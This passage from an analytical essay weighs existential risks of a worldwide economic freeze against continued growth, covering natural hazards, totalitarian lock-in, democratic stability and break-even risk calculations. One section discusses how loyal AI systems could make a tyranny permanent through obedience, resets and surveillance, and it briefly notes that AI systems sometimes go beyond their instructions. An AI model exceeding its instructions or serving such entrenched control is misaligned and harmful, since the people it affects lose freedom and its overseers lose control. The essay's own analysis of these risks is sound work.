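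A collapse would also be evidence that collapses are common. MacAskill gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of collapse in a century at our level of technology is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 40%. Their overall estimate is about 5%. If civilisation then collapses, they should be about 82% confident in the 40% figure, and expect a 33% chance that the rebuilt civilisation will collapse too. Recovering once is therefore only limited reassurance, especially if each rebuilding uses up more of the surface coal.

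In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill concludes that one reason to leave coal in the ground is that people might need it to industrialise again. Clover (2022), in a review of the book, thinks many people would find this reason for cutting emissions absurd or too abstract. It is certainly minor compared with the heat and dirty air that people suffer today. But it is directly relevant to a very long stagnation, because the longer people burn coal without switching to another energy source, the less likely their successors are to recover from a collapse.

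### Natural hazards

Asteroid impacts, eruptions and new diseases would continue whether or not the economy grew. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the greatest total risk that natural hazards could pose, including hazards nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant annual risk and calculated how high it could have been, given how long humanity has survived.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving that long. If it had been 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Based on the 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

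One objection is that a long record might reflect luck, since only species that survive can study their own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, the lucky survivors would mostly be those who developed science unusually early, so they would look back on a short history. When they modelled science as depending on a single chance step, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. The objection succeeds only if early science was almost impossible, which they find implausible, partly because some African groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

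Other evidence is also consistent with the limits. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years. A high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived through one of the worst, about 74,000 years ago.

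The table shows the most natural extinction risk that each limit allows.

| Annual limit | 100 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 6.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 11% | 68% |

Over Rice's millennium, the risk of natural extinction is probably 1% or less, and perhaps far less. The hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, 0.1% a year, is 870 times the lowest limit on natural extinction risk. Natural hazards would become important only if a freeze lasted for tens of thousands of years and people had made their own technology very safe. But the Earth may remain habitable for 500 million years, and over that time even a risk equal to the lowest limit would make extinction almost certain.

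Existing technology helps against some of these hazards. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. A stagnant world could build more such spacecraft, though they might not be enough against a ten-kilometre asteroid or a comet that appeared with only months of warning. It would also have to keep watching the sky, because astronomers can't predict most orbits reliably for many centuries ahead. Nobody can prevent a giant volcanic eruption, so people could only prepare for one by storing food and learning to grow it with less sunlight.

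Disease is the natural hazard that stagnation would be most likely to make worse. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics would still protect people, but bacteria would keep evolving resistance to the old drugs while nobody invented new ones. Travel can also spread a disease that would once have died out locally. The limits don't fully cover disease, because they apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen during human history. Even so, by those limits, natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards combined used to be, or 870 times on the lowest limit.

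Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their model. They note that technology might reduce natural risk, and that including this effect would only strengthen their case for growth. They are right, but for the next thousand years the effect strengthens their case very little.

### Growth as the source of the danger

Ecological critics think MacAskill's climber analogy is backwards and that the climb itself endangers civilisation. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, argues that efforts to control nature have repeatedly backfired and that more technology will not fix the damage. It also objects to the word "stagnation", because a steady-state economy would keep changing without total consumption continually rising. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) argues similarly that civilisation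 will collapse or turn totalitarian unless people learn to live with "enough".

The essay's main evidence comes from planetary boundaries, nine limits that scientists have proposed for things like climate change, fertiliser pollution and the loss of wild species. It reported that people had already crossed six of them, and in 2025 scientists concluded that a seventh, ocean acidification, had been crossed too. This is good evidence that the present economy is damaging the systems it depends on, but weaker evidence about extinction, because the boundaries mark where the risk of serious environmental change rises, and nobody has estimated the probability that crossing them would cause human extinction. The critics could fairly answer that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident that people would survive the damage.

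The usual economic reply is the original Kuznets argument, that pollution eventually falls as countries get richer. For carbon dioxide, the arithmetic is simple:

growth of emissions = growth of output − fall in emissions per dollar

Over the past few decades, world output has grown by about 3% a year while emissions per dollar of output have fallen by a little under 2% a year, so emissions have risen. The critics are therefore right that growth has made climate change worse so far. The economists' reply depends on clean technology spreading much faster than it has. There are signs that its spread is speeding up, since global fossil emissions have risen by less than 1% a year over the past decade, but emissions have not yet begun a lasting fall.

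Stopping growth at today's level would not satisfy the critics either, because a world whose economy and technology stayed as they are in 2026 would remain beyond seven of the nine planetary boundaries and keep adding carbon to the air every year. The critics want people to use far fewer resources than they do now. People in a steady-state economy could still invent better batteries or vaccines. Using less while technology improved would resemble the safest case in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, although the critics would probably doubt that better technology would make anyone safer.

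## Totalitarian lock-in

A government could ruin humanity's prospects while leaving most people alive. Rice removed AI, unforeseen risks and a category called "other" from Ord's list, but wondered whether he should have kept part of "other" because it includes totalitarian regimes. Ord estimated the risk from that whole category at about 1 in 50 over a hundred years. Keeping all of it would have raised Rice's range from 0.3–4% to roughly 2–6%, and it would have made up most of the risk at the low end.

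Totalitarian lock-in means a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely and no outside power can remove. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* links it to one of Ord's unrecoverable dystopias, the kind a few people force on everyone else. The regime would have to govern the whole world, or so much of it that no rival could challenge it. How long the regime has already lasted does not determine whether it qualifies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, count something as locked in once the range of likely long-run outcomes has narrowed greatly.

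The word "totalitarian" also excludes most dictatorships. An ordinary dictator mainly wants to stay in power, while totalitarian rulers try to remake people, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy and the news. The economist Bryan Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is still the best-known attempt to work out whether such a government could last.

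Neither the Soviet Union nor North Korea, the obvious historical examples, has been locked in. The Soviet Union always had powerful rivals and ended in 1991, 74 years after the revolution. North Korea has lasted 78 years under three generations of one family and survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. But it rules about 26 million people, depends heavily on China, and could still fall next year.

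To last a thousand years rather than 78, a regime would have to be far more stable than either of them. If it had a 1 in 74 chance of ending each year, it would have roughly a one in a million chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, its annual chance of ending would have to be about 0.07%, some twenty times lower.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years only because it lost a war. Caplan points out that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and that his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. If Hitler had been more cautious, he would probably have ruled until he died of natural causes, as Stalin and Mao did.

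Their deaths exposed the main weakness of such regimes, succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some critics of Stalin publish. Other party leaders removed him and stopped the public criticism. But they eventually ran out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they chose Gorbachev, whose modest reforms escaped his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death and moved towards a market economy.

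Caplan thinks communism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for the old policies. One reason was that they could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries, which senior officials saw first because they travelled. He doesn't think communism ended because it didn't work, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of people starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

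A regime can keep its officials from losing faith in its ideology by cutting itself off from other countries, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from the outside world and falls behind, until a foreign army can remove it at little risk. So a totalitarian government with free neighbours has to choose between giving up its ideology and losing the arms race.

A totalitarian world government would not be threatened by richer countries that its officials could visit or by foreign armies that could invade. It would still have to replace its leaders, but the candidates would have grown up without seeing a better society. The three totalitarian states that share the world in Orwell's *1984* would be nearly as stable, because each would only have to keep up with two other poor and stagnant countries.

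North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without producing a reformer. In an exchange in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, one reader suggested this was because dictators get rid of anyone as ruthless as themselves, so their successors tend to be milder, but can safely train a ruthless son. Another reader doubted that family succession selects for brutality, and a single example is not enough to settle the question.

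Caplan put numbers on his argument but admitted they were guesses. His numbers concern a world totalitarian government that appears within the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
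| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The overall figure works out at about 0.5% per century. The second and third rows differ by a factor of 250, so the number of governments affects his estimates far more than anything else on the list.

### A dictatorship in a world that has stopped growing

Isolating a country leads to stagnation, and Caplan says a regime can survive stagnation in the long run only if the rest of the world is stagnant too. He meant this as a warning about world government. But the same condition holds in Rice's freeze, in which every country stagnates and none has to be totalitarian.

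A freeze would therefore help North Korea's rulers. Their army would stop falling further behind, and their nuclear weapons would keep deterring an invasion because nobody would invent better missile defences. But a freeze in 2026 would leave South Korea more than twenty times as rich per person as the North, so an official who managed to visit Seoul would find it just as demoralising as before.

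*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that growth can also threaten rulers from inside their own countries. A ruler can collect more tax from a richer country, which gives him a reason to allow useful technology. But in the paper's model, an invention that raises everyone's output also makes him easier to overthrow, and he will block it if the second effect is large enough. He can't accept it in return for a promise of compensation, because nobody could make his successors keep the promise.

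In one version of the model, this could happen even if the invention makes no one more rebellious. Suppose a ruler has 100 battalions and 20 provinces, and knows that only five provinces are dangerous. He can put 20 battalions in each of those. A new industry then creates winners and losers in places he can't predict, so he has to spread his troops evenly, with five battalions in each province. Only five provinces are still dangerous, but each now faces a quarter of the force it did before.

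Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some countries industrialised late. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, industrial output per person in 1913 was 115 in Britain, 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia. The aristocracies of Britain and Germany felt secure enough to allow industry, while the rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia did not. The tsar's government feared that industry would threaten its power, but it changed its policy after losing the Crimean War. Industrial unrest then helped to bring about the revolution of 1905.

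If nothing new were invented, this source of trouble would disappear, and existing rulers should last longer. In the model, foreign threats also make rulers more willing to innovate, so a world government would have less reason to allow change. But a world government would not necessarily choose stagnation. Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers block new technology when their position is fairly strong but still under threat, while a completely secure ruler has no need to.

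The political turbulence that growth causes can also bring totalitarians to power. In Russia, it continued until 1917, when the Bolsheviks took over. So if stagnation made politics calmer, it would protect free governments as well as repressive ones. The risk of totalitarian lock-in would be very different if stagnation began while most powerful countries were democracies than if it had begun in 1942.

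### Living standards and support for democracy

The best-known argument that democracy needs growth comes from the economist Benjamin Friedman's 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He argues that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. In a growing economy, nearly everyone can be better off than they used to be, and then they mind less if someone else is catching up. When incomes stop rising, only the comparison with other people is left, and not everyone can come out ahead. Friedman expects this to make people less tolerant and less attached to democracy. This way of thinking is close to the zero-sum thinking that Chinoy and colleagues measured, although the link they found with growth was tiny.

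His evidence is mostly the political history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and he admits it includes a large exception. During the Depression, Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt and built a welfare state, while Germany, in a comparable slump, came under Hitler's rule. Stagnation may well make people want drastic change, but the kind of change seems to depend on the country's institutions and who is offering it.

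*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014 to study how people voted after systemic banking crises. Within five years of a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average. This is a relative increase, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to about 13%. The far left did not gain as much.

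The effect did not last. In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, a summary of the same research, Funke and colleagues report that a decade after a financial crisis, far-right voting no longer differed significantly from its historical average. They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions, or even after severe slumps in which the banks survived. They suggest that voters forgive an oil shock more readily than a crisis they can blame on bankers and politicians, especially if the government then rescues the banks.

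These results give only limited support to the idea that a freeze would lead to tyranny. A sudden end to growth would probably cause a banking crisis, since people borrow expecting higher incomes, and the first ten years could be politically dangerous. But if the pattern held, the remaining 990 years of Rice's millennium would be calmer. The study also measures votes, and many of the parties classed as far right had accepted democratic rules. After crises, governments lost support and parliaments became more divided. These changes make a country harder to govern, but they also make it harder for one party to take complete control.

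Funke and colleagues mention earlier work by Grüner and Brückner that linked low growth itself to extremist voting. Slow growth may have an effect that a recession is too brief to produce. No modern democracy has had a century without growth, so past elections can't show what would happen if people stopped expecting growth to return.

The evidence on whether democracies survive is better. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, measuring income per person in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. A democracy with an income below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years, compared with 33 years at $2,000–4,000 and 100 years at $4,000–6,000. No democracy fell in a country with an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in the mid-1970s. Growth also mattered, mostly in poor countries.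 In the poorest group, a democracy had about a 22% chance of falling in the year after incomes shrank and about an 8% chance in the year after they grew.

These figures suggest that a freeze would keep poor democracies fragile for as long as it lasted and leave rich ones fairly safe. They now seem to overstate the safety of rich democracies. Hungary and Turkey both passed Argentina's old income level and still became much less democratic in the 2010s, through elected leaders rather than coups. A democracy with an expected life of 100 years would also be unlikely to survive a thousand-year freeze.

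### Hard times for dictators

Poor economic performance can bring down dictators too. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) tested this using droughts in sub-Saharan Africa, since a government can't cause a drought by governing badly. It estimated that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) used weather and commodity prices in a similar way for 154 countries from 1963 to 2007, and found that faster growth makes a move towards democracy less likely in the short run.

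The usual explanation for why dictators are more vulnerable in bad years is that people have less to lose from a revolt and the government has less money to buy support. In a permanent freeze, however, incomes would be flat rather than falling, and people might come to regard that as normal. Droughts and crop failures would still occasionally put dictators in danger, but there is no reason to expect this to happen more often than it does today.

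It is also unclear whether this applies to totalitarian governments. Caplan observes that Stalin and Mao were most secure during famines, and North Korea's government survived the famine of the 1990s, which both suggest that it does not. The African governments were mostly weaker and less organised than these regimes. Hunger may be a much greater threat to a ruler who depends on buying support than to one with an extensive secret police.

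### The price of enforcing a halt

A deliberate halt to economic and technological progress would require some authority to find and stop anyone who broke it, because they could gain wealth or military power by doing so. Stagnation would need no such enforcement if ideas simply ran out.

Caplan (2008) warns that fear of global catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which might later turn totalitarian once there was no free country left to compare it with. He adds that a movement that believes the world is in grave danger will accept great sacrifices, and gives environmental extremism as an example. In a shorter version of the warning on Econlib (2008), he describes totalitarianism as possibly the greater threat.

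By his own estimates, the chance of a thousand-year tyranny would rise from 5% to 25% if enforcing a halt required a single world government. That increase of 20 percentage points is twice the existential risk that Ord assigned to unaligned AI over the next century. The comparison is very rough, because these are guesses by two different people about different periods. Still, someone who accepts both estimates should not assume that avoiding dangerous AI would justify a police state.

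The opposing view is that inspection does not require government. Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asked whether people would rather risk dying in a biological attack or let an international inspector look in their freezer when there was evidence against them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in most of the world's countries without governing any of them. It can do this because uranium plants are large and few.

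How intrusive enforcement has to be therefore depends on what is banned. Inspectors could probably monitor the biggest data centres and chip factories in much the same way as uranium plants. Stopping all new technology would require watching millions of scientists and programmers, since people can make discoveries with an ordinary laboratory or a laptop. A government could use the same system to watch journalists and opposition politicians. A ban this broad is more likely to end in lock-in than any other way of bringing about a freeze.

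### What advanced AI would add

Finnveden and colleagues think the technology most likely to make a regime permanent is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not exist yet. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that institutions built on it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

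One of the argument's three parts concerns memory. The writers of the Bible could not record what they would have thought about every later moral problem, but a regime could store an entire artificial mind and ask it about new ones. The regime could also correct errors in the digital copies and keep them in many places so that no local disaster destroyed them all.

The next part is obedience. Every past ruler has depended on soldiers, police and officials who had their own interests, and many rulers fell when these people changed sides. If AI systems that really shared the regime's goals did the essential work, including producing energy and commanding the army, the regime would not depend on anyone who could change sides. It could test the systems in thousands of simulated crises and reset any that began to change. The last part is defence. If loyal AI systems far outnumbered people, the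 regime could use them to watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon or a rival power.

This would remove nearly everything that ended the regimes in Caplan's history. An AI system need not die, so there would be no succession. A human ruler might not die either, if the same technology led to much longer lives. However, Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, since most lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao, the relevant cases here, were unusual in ruling until they died.

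All of this requires people to solve the alignment problem, at least well enough for AI of human ability. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time, partly because a dominant regime could use slow and inefficient methods without worrying about competitors. They argue only about feasibility and say little about how likely anyone is to try. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this century could decide the distant future.

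If they are right, a freeze before AGI would strongly protect against permanent tyranny. It would also stop several technologies that worried Caplan, such as brain scans that could reveal disloyal officials, drugs that make people docile, and government control over the genes of the next generation.

The effect depends heavily on when stagnation begins, though. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years because this is compatible with complete stagnation. A regime worried that its AI might learn something and change its mind could stop all scientific and social progress. Stagnation shortly before the development of loyal AI would therefore deny a dictator the best tool for staying in power. If it began shortly afterward, he would have that tool and nobody would be able to invent a way around it.

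### Surveillance and AI in 2026

Totalitarian lock-in may not require AGI. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI well below human ability in some areas, or even the right mix of other technologies, might be enough. A freeze now would preserve cameras, phones and language models, so it is worth asking how much these would help a would-be world dictator.

Surveillance is much cheaper than it used to be. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every sixty people. Software can now read messages and recognise faces at a tiny fraction of that cost. A chapter on nanotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book warns that a state that could track everyone's movements would have more power than any regime in history.

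Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a separate AI of human ability watches each person constantly. In 2022, renting enough computing power for one such watcher cost around $10 an hour. That comes to nearly $90,000 a year for each person, or over $700 trillion for the whole world, about six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of world output, which a determined dictator might pay. Prices have fallen since 2022, but a freeze would stop them falling further. A regime would not need to watch everyone this closely, since most people will never build a weapon.

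More surveillance might not help totalitarian governments much. Caplan argues that they were already good at controlling the public, and that after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. East Germany supports this view. Its police knew an enormous amount about its citizens, but it collapsed within months when the Soviet leadership would no longer send tanks to save it.

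Present AI might also help a regime find sceptics. A language model could read everything an official had written since childhood and look for signs of doubt, a crude version of the brain scans that Caplan imagined. It would catch careless people, but ambitious officials would learn to keep signs of doubt out of their writing. It would miss patient sceptics like Gorbachev, who spent thirty years as a loyal party man before he reached the top.

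Today's technology could probably make an existing dictatorship last longer, but on present evidence it seems to fall short of lock-in, mainly because it cannot guarantee obedience. In 2026 a government still needs loyal people to fight, repair power stations and arrest other people, and AI systems still sometimes go beyond their instructions. A ruler could store a model trained on his speeches and order his successors to consult it for ever, but they would be free to switch it off.

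### How likely such a regime is to arise

Lock-in would probably have to begin with the world's governments merging, or with one of them conquering the rest. Caplan's estimates for these cases can be turned into a simple formula, if we ignore worlds where the number of countries falls but not all the way to one:

chance of a thousand-year world tyranny = q × 25% + (1 − q) × 0.1%

q is the chance that the world ends up under one government. His overall 5% requires q to be almost 20%. He expected a world government to form gradually and peacefully, like the European Union, which he described as perhaps halfway to a regional government. That now looks less likely than in 2008, because Britain has left the union and no other region has formed one as close.

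Conquest looks even less likely in a stagnant world. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and without new technology none is likely to find a safe way to disarm the others. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in something like AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc take over the world. Caplan doubted that the country or bloc could keep the breakthrough secret for long enough. Either way, stagnation would prevent such a breakthrough.

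If a freeze that nobody had to enforce cut q to 2%, the formula would give about 0.6%. If a world government imposed the freeze, q would be 100% and the formula would give 25%. So the cause of the stagnation could easily matter more than the stagnation itself. The political damage that Friedman feared would raise the risk under an unenforced freeze, but several countries becoming dictatorships is still far from one dictatorship ruling all of them. On balance, an unenforced freeze would probably make a world tyranny less likely to arise than continued growth would, mainly because growth leads to advanced AI.

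### How likely it is to last

Once a world regime existed, stagnation would help it stay in power. No invention would enrich its opponents or make its army obsolete, and there would be no foreign country doing better. The closest historical parallel is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who were not totalitarian but restricted foreign contact and almost eliminated guns. They ruled for about 265 years, and their government fell fifteen years after an American fleet arrived in 1853, a kind of outside pressure that a world regime would not face.

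The regime would still have to replace its leaders. If each one ruled for 25 years, there would be about 40 handovers in a thousand years and 400 in ten thousand. The table shows the regime's chance of surviving them all, assuming that any reformer who became leader would end it and that nothing else would.

| Chance that a handover brings in a reformer | Regime survives 1,000 years | Regime survives 10,000 years |
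|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | effectively zero |
| 2% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 67% |

Reformers took power within a few years of the deaths of Stalin and Mao, so the historical rate is far above 2%. Without richer neighbours the rate would fall, but nobody knows how far. People have turned against cruel governments without a foreign example, and records of freer times would be hard to destroy completely. Provinces might also break away, and once one liberalised, the rest of the world would again have a freer society to compare itself with.

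A world tyranny with the technology of 2026 could therefore last for centuries, but probably not forever. In the meantime, it would increase other dangers. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states can respond well to a disaster once the leader takes it seriously, but with only one government in the world, nobody else could act if he didn't.

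If the freeze ends while the regime is still in power, however, its rulers could restart AI research under their own control, with no competitors to hurry them, and build the loyal systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe. A tyranny that would eventually have fallen at a handover of power might then become permanent.

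## Adding up the risks with and without growth

Nearly all estimates of existential risk are for the real world, where growth continues. To get a figure for a world without growth, someone has to adjust those estimates. Rice used the ones in Ord's *The precipice*, which cover the hundred years from 2020.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for 100 years | What Rice did with it |
|---|---|---|
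| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Left out as natural |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Left out as natural |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Left out as natural |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Kept |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Kept |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Kept |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Kept |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Reduced |
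| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Removed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Removed |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Removed |
| All of these together | 1 in 6 | |

These are one person's judgements. Ord asked readers to treat them as orders of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), was surprised that Ord claimed even that much precision. Aird also suspected that 1 in 1,000 was too high for other environmental damage, such as overpopulation and species loss. Ord's total assumes that people will take the dangers seriously and act on them. He thought the total would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

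Other people's estimates vary far more than threefold. Aird (2020) collected dozens of them in a database. For AI, the lowest is James Fodor's 0.05%, which covers only one route to catastrophe, and the highest is Buck Shlegeris's 50%. Fodor's figure for extinction from engineered pandemics is 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's for existential catastrophe. MacAskill put the total risk for this century at 1%. Aird warned that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people who made them had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers.

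In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the biggest risks without giving new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenarios and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the likely end of arms control and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes in both directions. No risk had changed by close to a factor of ten, and he had rounded most of his original estimates to roughly the nearest factor of ten. His update therefore gives no reason to change Rice's calculation much.

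### Rice's subtraction

The human-made risks in Ord's table, among which he counts natural pandemics, add up to about 19%. His own total is a little lower, partly because of rounding and partly because only one catastrophe can come first. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

Without the three rows Rice removed, the risks add up to about 3.6%, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics. His range of 0.3% to 4% depends on how much of that risk a freeze would prevent.

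The "other" row includes totalitarian regimes, and keeping all of it for that reason would make the range 2.3% to 5.6%. But the row also covers nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. A freeze would prevent dangerous new nanotechnology and most of the experiments, but it wouldn't change the risk from aliens. The right amount to keep depends on how much of the 2% Ord meant for dystopias, which he didn't specify. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI. Anyone who still held that view would expect a freeze to remove most of the row.

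The AI row has a similar problem. Ord mostly describes an AI system seizing control, but he also mentions people misusing very powerful AI or gradually handing over their power to it. Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate included these. If it includes misuse, Rice's method removes slightly too much risk for a freeze in 2026, since people could keep misusing existing systems.

If a freeze would remove three-quarters of the pandemic risk, as guessed earlier, keeping the "other" row would raise the total from 1.1% to 3.1%, still far below 19%.

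### A century's risk and today's rate

In the thread under leopold's post, Alex HT took Rice to mean that the hazard rate would fall from about 20% a century to about 1%. Trammell objected that 20% was the risk for the whole century, not the present rate. In his own example, a halt would only lower the rate from 1% per century to 0.8%. When Rice asked how he had got the 0.8%, Trammell said he had guessed that existing dangers made up "most" of the risk and had simply taken "most" to mean 80%.

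Rice and Trammell could both be right, because Rice compared a whole century with and without growth, while Trammell compared the rates just before and just after a halt. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.01% a year, which would add up to about 1% over a century if it stayed constant, but rises by 4.8% every year. By the end of the century the rate is about 1% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe during the century is about 20%. More than two-thirds of that risk falls in the last 25 years. Halting growth at the start would hardly change the rate that year, but it would prevent nearly all of the century's risk by keeping the rate from rising.

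Research in progress probably accounts for more of the danger in 2026 than the one-fifth Trammell guessed, because companies are now training much more capable AI systems than they were when he made that guess.

### When the frozen world catches up

Rice's and Trammell's numbers can be combined to give a break-even time. Suppose growth carries a 20% risk this century and complete safety afterwards, while a frozen world faces 0.8% a century for as long as it lasts. A 20% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.223, so

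break-even time = 0.223 ÷ 0.008 = about 28 centuries

On these figures, a freeze is safer over the next thousand years, with about an 8% chance of catastrophe compared with 20% under growth. Growth is safer only over periods longer than 2,800 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gave a break-even time of only 430 years, mainly because its frozen world is more than ten times as dangerous as the one assumed here.

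Different assumptions change the answer a great deal.

| Change to the example | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| No change | 2,800 years |
| The frozen world's risk is 0.3% a century, Rice's low figure | 7,400 years |
| The frozen world's risk is 4% a century, Rice's high figure | 560 years |
| The frozen world's risk is 10% a century, the rate in the simulation | 220 years |
| Growth carries only a 1% risk this century, as MacAskill estimated | 130 years |
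| The growing world still faces 0.5% a century after this one | 7,300 years |
| The growing world still faces 0.8% a century or more after this one | Never |

Ord expects some risk to remain after this century. He gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. If the remaining 50% is entirely the chance of an existential catastrophe, the growing world's cumulative hazard is about 0.69. A frozen world with a risk of 0.8% a century would take about 8,700 years to reach the same total.

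If growth later resumes and the dangerous century is as dangerous as it would have been without the freeze, the freeze only adds risk. After a thousand-year freeze, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 26% instead of 20%. To make up for this, people would have to use the thousand years to reduce the risk of the dangerous century from 20% to about 13%. After a hundred-year freeze, they would only have to reduce it to 19.4%. So a short freeze would need to bring only a little progress on safety to be worthwhile, at least on Trammell's low estimate of the present danger.

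### The same calculation with the tournament's forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers an alternative to Ord's estimates. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the chance of human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction. The first three rows of the table give the median forecasts, taken from Hadshar's summary for the Forecasting Research Institute and the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last two rows apply Rice's method, assuming the growing world becomes safe in 2100 and the frozen world's risk continues at the same rate forever.

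| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Break-even time if a freeze removes only the AI risk | 130 years | 160 years |
| Break-even time if a freeze removes everything except nuclear war | 1,060 years | 880 years |

The experts expected about six times as much danger as the superforecasters, but the two groups' break-even times are similar. Break-even time depends on how dangerous the frozen world is compared with the growing one, and the groups roughly agree about that. Resolving their disagreement about the overall level of risk would therefore do little to show whether a freeze lasting several centuries would be safer than growth.

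It matters how much of the risk outside AI a freeze would remove. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The rest may be their allowance for unknown technologies, most of which a freeze would prevent. The gap may also mean very little, since medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total.

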